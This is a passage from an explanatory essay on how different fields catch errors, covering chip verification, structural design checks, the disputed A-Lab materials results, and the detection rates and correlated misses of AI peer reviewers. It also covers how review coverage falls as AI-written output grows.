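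Such a low figure is compatible with good checking, because one serious fault anywhere can mean another round of manufacture. Suppose a chip has 100 blocks and each is independently right 98% of the time. Then 13% of chips will have no faulty blocks. If each block is right only 97% of the time, that share falls to 5%. A small decline in the quality of the blocks, or a modest increase in their number, could therefore produce a drop as large as the one in the survey.

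Blocks that work individually may also fail together. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* notes that a product can fail even when its formal properties pass and its software has run on an emulated chip, because of how hardware, software and power management interact under real conditions. Logic errors are still a major reason for remaking chips. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *ASIC/IC Trends With A Focus On Factors Of Silicon Success*, an account of an earlier edition of the survey, changing, incorrect and incomplete specifications are often behind these errors. Checking a design against its specification would not have caught errors that came from the specification itself.

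Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8% of participants use AI or machine learning beyond pilot projects, but the survey's definition includes much older methods, and only 9.0% describe AI as broadly integrated. Siemens also warns that its data don't establish what causes chip failures, AI included. Harder chip designs may lead to both more AI use and more failures.

Teams catch most faults in first silicon before customers receive the chip. The survey's evidence on faults that get past this stage comes from FPGA projects, where participants reported more faults reaching production than before. Chip design has some of the best automated checks in engineering, and teams spend about half of their project time on verification, but they still need to test the physical chip to find faults they missed.

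### Design codes, checkers and a signature

Structural engineers don't build trial versions of most bridges or office blocks, so they rely much more heavily on checks done on paper. The main check compares the design with a *design code*, a published standard for how much load to assume, how to calculate the strength of each part and how much margin to leave.

Suppose the same beam also carries 5 kN/m from the permanent weight of the floor, in addition to the 20 kN/m from people and furniture. The European code typically multiplies permanent loads by 1.35 and variable ones by 1.5, which gives a design load of 36.75 kN/m. With supported ends that are free to rotate, the greatest bending moment is wL²/8, or 165 kN·m. If the beam can resist 140 kN·m, it is at 118% of its capacity and the engineer must choose a bigger one.

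With clamped ends, the greatest moment is wL²/12, or 110 kN·m, and the beam appears to be at 79% of its capacity. A program can make this comparison instantly and will approve the beam. The design code and the arithmetic are sound, but the result depends on the engineer's description of the supports. A program can therefore carry out much of a code check, but someone still has to decide what goes into it.

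The buckling length from the opening example is similar. The load at which a slender column buckles is proportional to 1/L², where L is the length over which the column can bend sideways. An engineer who wrongly assumes that a floor braces the column halfway up will halve L and overestimate the buckling load by a factor of four.

An independent check is meant to catch such errors. In the weaker version, a colleague reads through the calculation. In the stronger version, the checker does a new calculation from the drawings without looking at the original, then compares the results. A colleague who reads "ends clamped" in the original may accept it and check only the arithmetic that follows, while someone who starts from the drawings has to decide what the supports are. For the most complex road bridges in Britain, a separate organisation does the check.

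A named engineer then takes responsibility for the design, in many countries by signing or sealing the drawings under a licence that the authorities can revoke. The signature gives that engineer a strong reason to make sure somebody has looked for errors, although signing doesn't itself detect any. It also shows everyone whom to ask about a late change.

The collapse of two walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City in 1981, which killed 114 people, shows how this can fail. In the original design, long rods ran from the roof through the upper walkway to the lower one. To make assembly easier, the builders replaced each rod with two shorter ones, so the lower walkway hung from the upper one. This doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. The drawings with the change carried the engineer's stamp, but nobody had recalculated the connection. The engineers responsible lost their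 licences in Missouri.

It is hard to say how often checkers miss errors of this kind, because structural engineering has no established detection rate for its independent checks comparable with the one from the BMJ's planted errors. Counting collapses is a poor substitute because safety margins hide most mistakes. A beam 20% weaker than its designer thought may stand for fifty years before unusually deep snow brings it down.

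There is also no established figure for how many AI-written structural calculations contain errors that a checker would miss. Both could be measured by planting wrong supports, missing loads and wrong buckling lengths in real calculations, then counting how many of these errors people and AI systems find. Textbook problems would be a poor test because they usually state the supports and loads, and much of the danger is in choosing them.

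### The A-Lab's new materials

Laboratory experiments seem to offer the surest check, because a predicted material either forms in the furnace or doesn't. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, was built to test such predictions with very little human involvement. AI software proposes a recipe for a compound, and robots mix the powders, heat them and examine the product with X-rays. If the compound hasn't formed, the software proposes another recipe.

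Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (*Nature*, 2023) that in 17 days the A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 novel compounds it attempted.

The dispute that followed was about how to read the X-ray results. In powder diffraction, X-rays bounce off the regularly spaced layers of atoms in a crystal and produce peaks at particular angles. The angles depend on the spacing between layers, and the heights depend on which atoms are where. Software compares the measured pattern with the one calculated for the predicted compound.

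Different materials can have very similar X-ray diffraction patterns. X-rays scatter off electrons, and chromium has 24 electrons while iron has 26, so swapping the two metals barely changes the peaks. A computation may predict a crystal in which each metal has its own fixed positions, but in the furnace the metals may mix at random over those positions. The ordered crystal often has a few additional weak peaks. If these are missing or lost in the noise, a program that looks mainly for a good overall match can mistake the mixed material for the predicted one. A material reported as new may then be a mixed version that chemists have known for decades.

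In 2024 a group including the chemists Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave published a reanalysis of the A-Lab's data. They argued that about two-thirds of the claimed compounds were probably known materials of this mixed kind, and that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

Szymanski and his colleagues replied with an *Author Correction* (2026). They had reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand and concluded that the platform had been right about 36 of 40 reported successes. The other four were inconclusive from X-ray diffraction alone. They removed one further compound because it had mistakenly been in the training data. They also acknowledged that readers had misinterpreted "novel", by which they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The title now says "inorganic materials".

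The A-Lab's success rate therefore falls from 41 out of 58 (71%) to 36 out of 57 (63%) if the compound from the training data is also removed from the targets. That is still impressive for a laboratory running largely by itself, and reviewers for *Nature* assessed the new analysis. But the critics were right that "new to the platform" is a much smaller claim than most readers would have taken from the original title.

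The correction is less conclusive about what the powders were. A careful person may read a diffraction pattern better than the A-Lab's software did, but has only the same pattern to read. If X-rays can't distinguish an ordered crystal from a mixed one, repeating the analysis won't help. Neutron diffraction can often distinguish them, because neutrons scatter off atomic nuclei, and chromium and iron differ much more in how they scatter neutrons than in how they scatter X-rays. It needs a reactor or a large accelerator, so using it on every sample would be slow and expensive, but it would be reasonable for any compound that a team wants to announce as new.

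The experiment was carried out as described, and the powders exist. The error came in drawing conclusions from the measurements, a step that needs an oracle, or a way to tell whether a result is correct, just as a software test does. Whether a material is already known has to be checked separately, because running the furnace can't show it. OpenAI's claim about the Erdős problems also mistook known results for new ones.

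Similar care is necessary when a laboratory tests molecules or proteins that an AI system has designed, because a hit rate without controls is weak evidence that the designs are good. Suppose that a team makes 50 proteins meant to stick to a virus, and 8 of them give a signal, a hit rate of 16%. If 10% of unrelated proteins also give a signal, because they stick to everything or to the equipment, then about 5 of the 8 hits could be spurious. The team needs to test unrelated proteins under the same conditions to measure this background rate. It also needs to test a protein that is known to stick to the virus, since otherwise a failed test could mean either a bad design or a broken instrument. To credit the AI, the team should compare the hit rate with that of an older design method on the same target.

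### How late discovery changes the value of early checks

The same mistake costs more to correct at each stage. For a chip, the stages look roughly like this:

| Where the fault comes to light | Wait for a result | What correcting it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation or formal check | Minutes to days | Editing the code |
| FPGA prototype | Hours to weeks | Editing the code and reloading the board |
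| First silicon | Months | New manufacturing masks, which can cost millions of dollars, and another wait |
| Customers' products | Possibly years | A software workaround, if there is one, or a recall |

Faults in silicon are also harder to diagnose. An engineer can see every signal in every cycle of a simulation, but only a small fraction of them in a finished chip.

An early check is worth doing if it costs less, including the time lost to false alarms, than it saves on average by catching faults early. If a design has a fault with probability p, the check finds it with probability d, and correcting it late costs E more than correcting it early, the average saving is p·d·E.

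Suppose a design has a 20% chance of containing a fault, and a weak check finds 30% of faults. The check then has a 6% chance of catching one. If a fault on a website costs an extra $2,000 to correct after release, the check is worth $120. If a fault in a chip costs an extra $5 million, the same check is worth $300,000, enough to pay an engineer for months. This is why chip designers put so much effort into proofs and huge simulations, while many website developers sensibly release their code and watch for complaints. An AI system that writes faultier designs, or that people understand less well, raises the chance of a fault and makes the check worth more in both cases.

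Buildings are an extreme case because a design error may go unnoticed until a rare load arrives, and people may then die. A test under everyday loads is little guide to a building's strength in a storm. Engineers therefore have to rely almost entirely on early checks, which justifies paying a second organisation to redo a calculation that is probably right.

The A-Lab's furnace is closer to the website, because a bad prediction wasted only a few hours. The lab tried 58 targets in 17 days, so it had little reason to study each prediction at length first. The serious mistakes came afterwards, in published claims about the products that took until 2026 to correct. A laboratory like this benefits most from extra checking after it measures its products and before it announces the results.

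## AI systems as reviewers, and whether several checks add up

Human referees are short of time, and an AI system can read a whole paper in minutes, usually for a few dollars or less. Some reviewers already rely on such systems without permission. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Pangram, a company that detects AI-written text. Pangram classified 21% of the reviews for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-generated, although the conference's rules forbade such reviews.

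### From a paper to a list of faults

*FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful system, which checks a paper claim by claim. An AI model lists the paper's claims and splits any whose parts need different evidence. Four agents then look for that evidence. One searches for earlier work that undermines a claim to novelty, and checks whether the cited papers support the sentences that cite them. The others redo the derivations, compare the described method with the code, and examine whether the experiments are fair. If the authors have released their code, the system also tries to run it. A run counts as evidence only if it uses the same data, measure and model as the claim.

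FactReview labels each claim as supported, flawed, questioned (when the authors might have an explanation) or unverified, and cites the passage, line of code or log behind each label. An AI model judges the evidence, and an ordinary program applies fixed rules to turn those judgments into labels. When the researchers let the model apply the rules itself, the share of faulty claims labelled as supported rose from 6.8% to 12.4%.

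One paper in the FactReview study presented software that generates textured 3D city scenes from written instructions. FactReview ran the software on the same scene with the instructions "university campus" and "industrial district", and found that the code passed the same descriptions to the part that draws the textures in both cases.

Only 28 of the 300 papers in the study had code. FactReview completed at least one experiment for 14 of them and obtained valid evidence about a claim for 8, so it did most of its checking by reading. It identified 76.4% of the claims that human annotators considered flawed or questionable. Removing the literature check lowered this figure by 14.6 percentage points, more than removing any other branch did. The study's comparison with rival systems is somewhat biased towards FactReview, because one of its early stages proposed the claims that the annotators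 then checked and added to.

### Real errors and false alarms

*Recall* is the share of real errors that a reviewer finds, or 1 minus the miss rate for individual errors. *Precision* is the share of reported errors that are real. High recall means little by itself, as does the low miss rate of a referee who rejects every paper. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three freely available models whether published articles contained "clear errors", and all three answered yes for most of the articles. One, Gemma 3 27B, reported clear errors in almost every article.

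A tool with low precision can use up the time it was meant to save. Suppose a tool finds the one real error in a paper but also reports 15 false ones, a precision of about 6%. If a person needs six minutes to check each report, all 16 take 96 minutes, almost as long as the BMJ's reviewers spent on a whole manuscript. At 50% precision, there would be two reports, which would take 12 minutes to check.

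Running a weak tool repeatedly gives a person more reported issues to read. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that reports ten issues per run, with a 10% chance that they include a critical error. After ten runs, a person has about 100 issues to read for every critical error found.

AI reports can also save reviewers a lot of time. Yue and colleagues asked ten students with reviewing experience to review 36 papers under different conditions. Working alone, the students found an average of 5.6 known issues per paper in 95.6 minutes. With a FactReview report, they found 9.4 in 24.8 minutes, including time spent checking the report's evidence. Experienced referees might gain less, since they would probably find more issues unaided.

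### How many errors AI reviewers find

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test. The researchers planted 357 errors, ranging from typos and small numerical errors to reversed conclusions, in 30 new preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They tested twelve AI reviewers. Their own system, Skepthical, found the most errors in astrophysics (70.6%), and GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found the most in machine learning (81.1%). These rates are much higher than those of the BMJ's human reviewers, but the papers and errors were too different for a direct comparison.

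Results depended heavily on the instructions. In astrophysics, Claude Code found 28.8% of the errors when the researchers simply asked for a referee report and 61.0% when they gave it detailed instructions, with the same model and tools. With the short request, the agent read the paper and replied, whereas the detailed instructions led it to write scripts that recalculated the paper's numbers. Even then, it never opened a cited paper, although it could have. Skepthical, which has to retrieve cited papers, found 46.7% of the faulty citations in astrophysics, compared with 26.7% for Claude Code.

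Zubeldia and colleagues also ran the reviewers on clean copies of the papers. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the complaints were clearly false. This figure probably makes the reviewers look more accurate than they are, because an AI model had already filtered out vague complaints and the figure excludes ambiguous ones. Complaints about mathematics were much less reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Other AI models made most of these judgments, and the researchers compared the grading of detections with a human's for only one paper.

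Two other tests with planted errors gave similar results. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best system, GPT-5.5, found 71. It made 512 comments, and Litvak did not measure how many of the comments about other issues were right. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields. The best combination, GPT-5.5 running in the open-source tool OpenAIReview, found 71.6% of them. When the researchers offered the tool to the public, users liked 1.44 comments for every one they disliked, and complained mostly about false alarms and trivial objections.

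Planted errors may be easier to find than the ones authors make themselves. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a test that used 83 papers containing 91 real errors that their authors had acknowledged. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, had a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%, which means that about one in 16 of the errors it reported was real, roughly the same as in the example above.

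Jayaram and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, later tested newer systems on 29 of SPOT's errors, all in equations or proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them with a single request. Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which divides a paper into parts and uses more computation on the difficult ones, found 89.7%.

The recall figures of 21.1% and 89.7%, from a year apart, are not directly comparable. The lower figure also covers other kinds of error, including duplicated images, of which o3 found none. When allowed four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs. Google's researchers also graded more generously, accepting any description logically equivalent to the known error. They don't report the tool's precision on these papers. In surveys after two trials with conference authors, 55.8% and 64.8% of respondents described its feedback as mostly or entirely factual.

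### Conclusions that don't follow

A reviewer that spots wrong numbers may still overlook a conclusion that doesn't follow from the results. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested this by editing 133 papers on AI so that their claims no longer matched their evidence. In one paper, they changed the claim that a model outperformed certain earlier models to say that it outperformed all existing ones. They also made harmless edits, such as switching between American and British spelling.

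Twelve automatic reviewers then reviewed the original and edited papers. The faulty reasoning did not affect any reviewer's score, tone or attention to soundness significantly more than the harmless edits did. The researchers also simulated a reviewer that always mentioned the fault and lowered its score. The test easily distinguished this reviewer from the twelve, so it would have detected a good one. But because it measured average changes in whole reviews, it could have missed a reviewer that mentioned some faults in passing.

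The models in that study included GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, which are now old. Newer systems can identify many similar faults. Nguyen and colleagues found 36.8% of their planted reasoning faults with a single request and 68.4% with OpenAIReview. This evidence is indirect because the faults were different and the researchers counted specific comments. A current model might well point out a faulty inference and still recommend the paper as strongly as before. Dycke and Gurevych have published their edited papers, so anyone can repeat their test with current models.

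### Grading written proofs

*Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) compares AI and expert grading of written proofs from a public competition on research problems in number theory. The competition drew 228 submissions with 4,802 pages of written proofs. Three AI models graded solutions as correct, partial or seriously flawed, and agreed with the experts on 66.2% of the written proofs. A grader that always gave the most common grade would have agreed on 39.4%.

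The researchers then gave the models separate summaries of each proof and its supporting code, along with a list of conflicts between them. Wrongly accepted proofs fell from 7.1% to 4.9% of all verdicts, but the models rejected correct proofs more often, and overall agreement dropped to 63.3%.

The 7.1% includes verdicts on correct proofs, so the actual miss rate is higher. At least 60.6% of the proofs were not correct, which puts the miss rate without the summaries between about 7% and 12%. The experts had also read AI summaries and used an AI agent to check parts of the solutions, so their verdicts weren't entirely independent of AI.

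Reviewers sometimes disagree about how serious a mistake is. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), two human graders agreed on the quality of a student's solution 86.67% of the time, while a human and an AI model agreed 67.33% of the time. The model often found a real mistake but penalised it more heavily than the human graders did. It also sometimes marked students down for taking a different approach from the instructor's.

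### When checks fail together

If one reviewer misses too many errors, an obvious remedy is to add another. Suppose that each of two checks misses 20% of errors. If they miss errors independently, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they always miss the same ones, the second check adds nothing and the figure stays at 20%. For miss rates m₁ and m₂, the share of errors that both checks miss is:

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

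Here ρ is the correlation between the two checks' misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent. The square root is the product of the misses' standard deviations, because a yes-or-no event with probability m has a standard deviation of √(m(1 − m)). If each check misses 20% of errors and the correlation is 0.5, both miss the same error 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12% of the time, compared with 4% if they were independent. The second check still helps, but it misses 60% of the errors that got past the first.

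John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed in 1986 that programs written separately don't necessarily fail independently. Some engineers hoped to make software safer by having several teams write the same program and using the majority result. Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions from one specification, and ran them all on a million test inputs. The average version failed on 0.07% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 expected if failures were independent. Students who had never worked together made similar mistakes on the harder parts of the problem.

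AI graders show the same pattern more strongly. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, had three inexpensive models grade 1,000 proofs of olympiad problems, with a correct solution for reference. Human graders had failed 659 of the proofs, and the published rates imply that the models passed this many of them:

| Grader | Bad proofs passed | Miss rate |
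|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63 | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 18% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 183 | 28% |
| All three together | 45 | 7% |
| All three, if their misses were independent | 3 | 0.5% |

Requiring all three models to approve a proof therefore let through about fourteen times as many bad proofs as would be expected if their errors were independent. It also rejected 22% of the good proofs, compared with 9% for a majority vote. Some of the 45 may be borderline proofs or human grading mistakes, which would make the models look more alike in their errors than they are.

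Asking the same model again is a still weaker check. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) had one model vote eight times on whether each proof contained an error, and people then checked 600 of the proofs. Of the proofs cleared by all eight votes, 7.5% still had a substantive error. The published shares imply that more faulty proofs were cleared by all eight votes than by exactly seven. If the votes were independent and equally reliable, this would happen only if each vote missed about nine in ten faulty proofs, and most faulty proofs would then have been cleared by at least seven votes. Most were cleared by fewer, so the model evidently misses some errors almost every time.

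Combining different reviewers finds more errors. In Litvak's test, the best system found 71 of 100 errors and all the systems together found 93. Nguyen and colleagues raised recall from 71.6% to 83.3% by combining six models. But the gains are limited because systems tend to miss the same errors. If the eleven systems in Litvak's test had missed errors independently, each error would have had about a 1 in 6,500 chance of getting past all of them. Seven of the 100 did, and all seven were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the authors' statement that they had reported every measure and exclusion, and no system flagged the omission. Combining reviewers also combines their false alarms, which neither study measured.

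Zubeldia and colleagues found correlations of 0.2 to 0.54 between pairs of reviewers. The highest was between two systems that both behave like a referee without special instructions. Skepthical and the fully instructed Claude Code had a correlation of 0.27 overall and only about 0.04 on numerical errors. Of the 45 numerical errors, Skepthical missed 9 and Claude Code missed 4, which implies that they both missed only one of the same errors.

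The correlation between Skepthical and Claude Code was just as low on faulty citations, but Skepthical missed 24 of the 45 and Claude Code missed 33, so both missed 18. Independent checks help little when each one is weak. Independence is also hard to get by using the same kind of AI reviewer from another company. A second check that uses different evidence, such as a recalculation after a reading, is more likely to find what the first one missed.

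### An executable check or another reader

Optimists expect AI reviewers to give paper-based fields something close to an executable check, one that is inexpensive, available to everyone and quick to rerun. Jayaram and colleagues argue that people can't keep up with AI-assisted research any other way. They estimate that one request to a current model per new preprint would have caught more than half of the errors they tested. When they offered their tool to authors before a machine-learning conference, 35.4% of the 733 survey respondents said it had found gaps in their theory that took more than an hour to fix. At a conference on theoretical computer science, where authors write proofs more carefully, the figure was 11.6%. Authors who found the tool useful may have been more likely to respond.

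The opposing view is that an AI reviewer only moves the judgment to another fallible reader, which authors will learn to satisfy. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) makes this criticism of tools that predict human scores or imitate human reviews, which produce more verdicts without adding any checking.

In their mathematical model, reviewers verify a share q of papers and judge the rest by substitutes such as benchmark scores and polish. If reviewers can only just verify every claim and the number of claims then doubles, q falls from 1 to 1/2. The correlation between a paper's score and its true value is 1/√(1 + (1 − q)²v), where v is the noise in the substitutes relative to the real variation between papers. With v = 4, the correlation falls from 1 when q is 1 to 0.71 when q is 1/2 and 0.49 when q is 1/10. As q falls, authors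 gain more from polishing their papers and relatively less from getting them right, until they do best by putting no effort into correctness.

You et al. call this collapse the default outcome, but they infer it from their assumptions, especially that checking capacity stays the same while claims multiply, and have not measured it. They cite an experiment at NeurIPS in 2024 in which authors could satisfy an AI checklist assistant with invented justifications. They also favour using AI to run checks and produce evidence that others can inspect, so they agree with the optimists more than their warnings suggest.

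Even honest authors can make an AI reviewer's approval uninformative. Suppose a tool always misses the same 30% of errors, and an author fixes everything it reports before submitting. If the journal runs the same tool, it will find nothing, though 30% of the original errors remain. The paper is much better, but the editor learns nothing new from the journal's clean report. A different tool would help somewhat. On the astrophysics papers, the correlation of 0.27 implies that Claude Code would find about 41% of the errors that Skepthical missed, compared with 61% of all errors.

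The evidence supports using AI reviewers to find errors, especially before submission, when an author who knows the work can quickly dismiss false alarms. But it doesn't justify trusting their approval as much as a proof kernel's, because the best systems still miss a fifth or more of planted errors in most tests, and changing their instructions can double the number they find. None of these tests measured the share of errors caught in papers that had been revised until the AI reviewer flagged nothing more, though many authors will use the tools this way.

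Some parts of a review, such as recalculating a total or running the authors' code, come close to an executable check. How much an AI reviewer can check this way depends on what authors release as well as on the AI. FactReview obtained valid evidence from running code for only 8 of 300 papers, mostly because the others had no code to run. A journal that required working code and data would give its AI reviewers much more to check.

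## How the fields compare

Fields differ in what decides whether work is correct, how long the decision takes and how many errors get past it:

| Field | What returns the verdict | Time and cost of a check | Measured miss rate | Errors that typically survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formalised mathematics | A proof assistant's kernel | 3 to 28 minutes for the Riemann proof on a large machine, after about 21 hours of compiling | Not measured | A formal statement that differs from the claim |
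| Mathematics on paper | Referees | Up to weeks of an expert's time, usually unpaid | Not measured | A wrong step in a long argument, or a fault in code the proof relies on |
| Software | A test suite, then a reviewer | Usually minutes of computing, plus a developer's time | About 25% of wrong programs | Incomplete fixes and cases nobody tested |
| Chip design | Simulation and formal checks, then the chip itself | Minutes to days on a computer; months and possibly millions of dollars in silicon | 43% of small planted faults, for one set of testbenches | Rare cases, faults between blocks, wrong specifications |
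| Data analysis | A rerun of the script, then a reader | About a day for a small team | 53% of known mismatches between paper and code, for the best AI models | Wrong exclusions and other faults that every rerun repeats |
| Structural engineering | An independent checker, helped by design-code software | An engineer's working time | Not measured | Wrong supports, loads or lengths |
| Laboratory science | Measurements, then referees | Hours per sample in the A-Lab; about two hours per paper for a medical reviewer | About 70% of planted errors in medical papers; not measured for experiments | Wrong readings of real measurements |

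The software figure is a rough estimate from the audit by Yao and colleagues. The others come from Bhadra's altered circuits, Baumgärtner and Gurevych's collection of mismatches, and the errors planted for the BMJ's reviewers.

These percentages can't be used to rank the fields, because they measure different things. The software figure is the share of wrong programs that pass every test. The chip and medical figures are shares of individual errors that go undetected, so they overstate how often work with several errors gets through.

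Some of the missing figures also matter more than others, since a kernel's miss rate for honest mistakes must be tiny, whereas the rate for structural checks could be almost anything. Mathematicians also have ways to look for the errors a kernel can't catch. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that Sutherland checked whether the Riemann theorem could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. A formal statement containing a wrong definition would probably fail this test.

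### How much of the work anyone checks

A miss rate applies only to work that somebody checks. If reviewers read a share c of the outputs, chosen without regard to quality, they see a share c of the wrong ones and catch 1 − m of those. The share of wrong outputs that gets through is therefore:

1 − c(1 − m)

A reviewer who reads a random fifth of the work and misses 70% of the wrong outputs in it catches 6% of all wrong outputs (0.2 × 0.3) and lets 94% through. An automatic check that runs on all the work might let through only 5%. Even a perfect reviewer who read a random fifth of the work would let 80% through. Choosing what to read helps somewhat. If the first reviewer's fifth contains 60% of the wrong outputs, 82% get through.

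Coverage falls when output grows and the number of reviewers doesn't. Suppose reviewers can read 100 outputs a week, a fifth of all outputs are wrong, and reviewers miss 30% of the errors in what they read (m = 0.3). At 100 outputs a week, 20 are wrong and 6 get through. At 200 a week, 40 are wrong, but reviewers still catch only 14, so 26 get through. Doubling the output more than quadruples the number of missed errors, even though m hasn't changed.

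Code written by AI agents already often goes without a recorded review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular open-source projects and found no recorded review for 61%. Maintainers may have looked at some of these without leaving a comment. In the pull requests that had discussion, agents wrote 72% of the comments.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found higher review coverage in public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Somebody other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so it may have more to do with who uses AI heavily than with how reviewers treat AI code. The review rate for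 the heaviest users of automation fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before they had AI agents.

Written research has the same shortage of readers and fewer automatic checks. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) suggests that experts should judge specific errors alleged by an AI system instead of searching whole papers themselves. The paper's system, OSVerify, reported mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it reviewed, although a mistake in a paper doesn't necessarily make its theorem false. This approach could let a few experts cover many more papers, but they would not see errors that the AI system missed.

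### When developers double their output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests each merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. Only part of that increase was due to AI. By comparing developers with colleagues in the same months, the researchers estimated that adopting and using AI multiplied a developer's pull requests by 1.46.

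The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

How much this matters depends on how good the AI reviewer is. Suppose human reviewers catch half of the faults in a pull request when they comment and none when they approve it silently. The share of faults they miss then rises from roughly 80% to 90%. An AI reviewer that caught 15% of faults, independently of the human reviewers, would offset this rise through its wider coverage. But with 3.1 times as many pull requests and the same rate of faults in each, it would have to catch about 90% to keep the total number of missed faults from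 growing.

The company's own figures show no obvious harm. The merge rate fell gradually from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, did not become a larger share of all changes. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right, but it is weaker evidence about hidden faults because developers only revert what somebody has noticed. The merge rate is also a less informative measure of quality when half of all pull requests get an approval without comment.

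Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar limit across more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Developers who had adopted all three generations of AI coding tools made 180% more commits (saved changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. The researchers attribute the difference to the work people still do after the code is written, such as reviewing it and launching the product.

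They estimate how easily AI output can replace this human effort as an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which is low. A simplified, one-stage version of their model shows what that implies. Let X be the amount of code and H the human effort that follows, both equal to 1 at the start and equally important. Output is then:

(½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 is 1 − 1/0.25. If X rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises by 24%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

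A release can contain any number of changes, so developers may also be putting more into each one. Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at four app marketplaces, where they found more new apps but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The extra apps may be worse, or users may take time to discover them. The study doesn't separate review from other human work, so the doubled load on reviewers at the company in He and colleagues' study is more direct evidence that review is a bottleneck. Both studies concern a field with an executable standard. Tests run on every change with almost no effort, but they leave enough unsettled that developers still want a person to review the code.

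### How cheap verdicts train the producer

A check that takes almost no effort can also help to train an AI system. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem, and a program scores its final answer 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. In a common version, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored above the group's average. If the attempts are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

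This kind of training requires many verdicts. In *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026), even a small training run scored about 61,000 answers in around three hours. A person spending six minutes on each answer would need about 6,100 hours, or three years of full-time work. AI companies evidently value automatic verdicts. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on environments for this kind of training.

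Easy checks also help while the model is working. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes how an agent can write its own tests and revise until it passes them, so it can usually recover from a poor decision along the way. He estimates that on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, agents can complete jobs around 20 times longer than on METR's standard tasks, where he had expected a factor of about 4. This estimate is his judgment from a few large projects, not a measurement.

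Greenblatt also thinks that whether agents can check their own work during a task matters more than whether trainers can check it in training. He says agents do much better on tasks they can check themselves than on tasks only the trainers can check, and that performance drops less between those and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. If he is right, fields could get more out of AI by giving agents good tests to run, even without retraining the model.

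METR's *Research Update* (2025) proposed that AI systems would do better on work that a program can score than on work that someone has to judge as a whole. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* later tried to confirm this and found almost no evidence for it. An AI model rated METR's tasks on about 25 features, including whether an agent could check its own score with little effort. The analysis tested whether agents did better than expected on tasks with each feature. None of the measures of ease of checking showed a significant effect in the expected direction.

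This result is only weak evidence against Greenblatt's claim, because a program can score every task in the set. Looking for the effect there is like studying whether height helps in basketball by comparing professional players, who are nearly all tall. The analyst makes much the same point and still believes that agents are unusually strong on some kinds of task. But the result suggests that, within software, ease of checking is not a simple guide to what agents can do.

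### Whether the gains carry over

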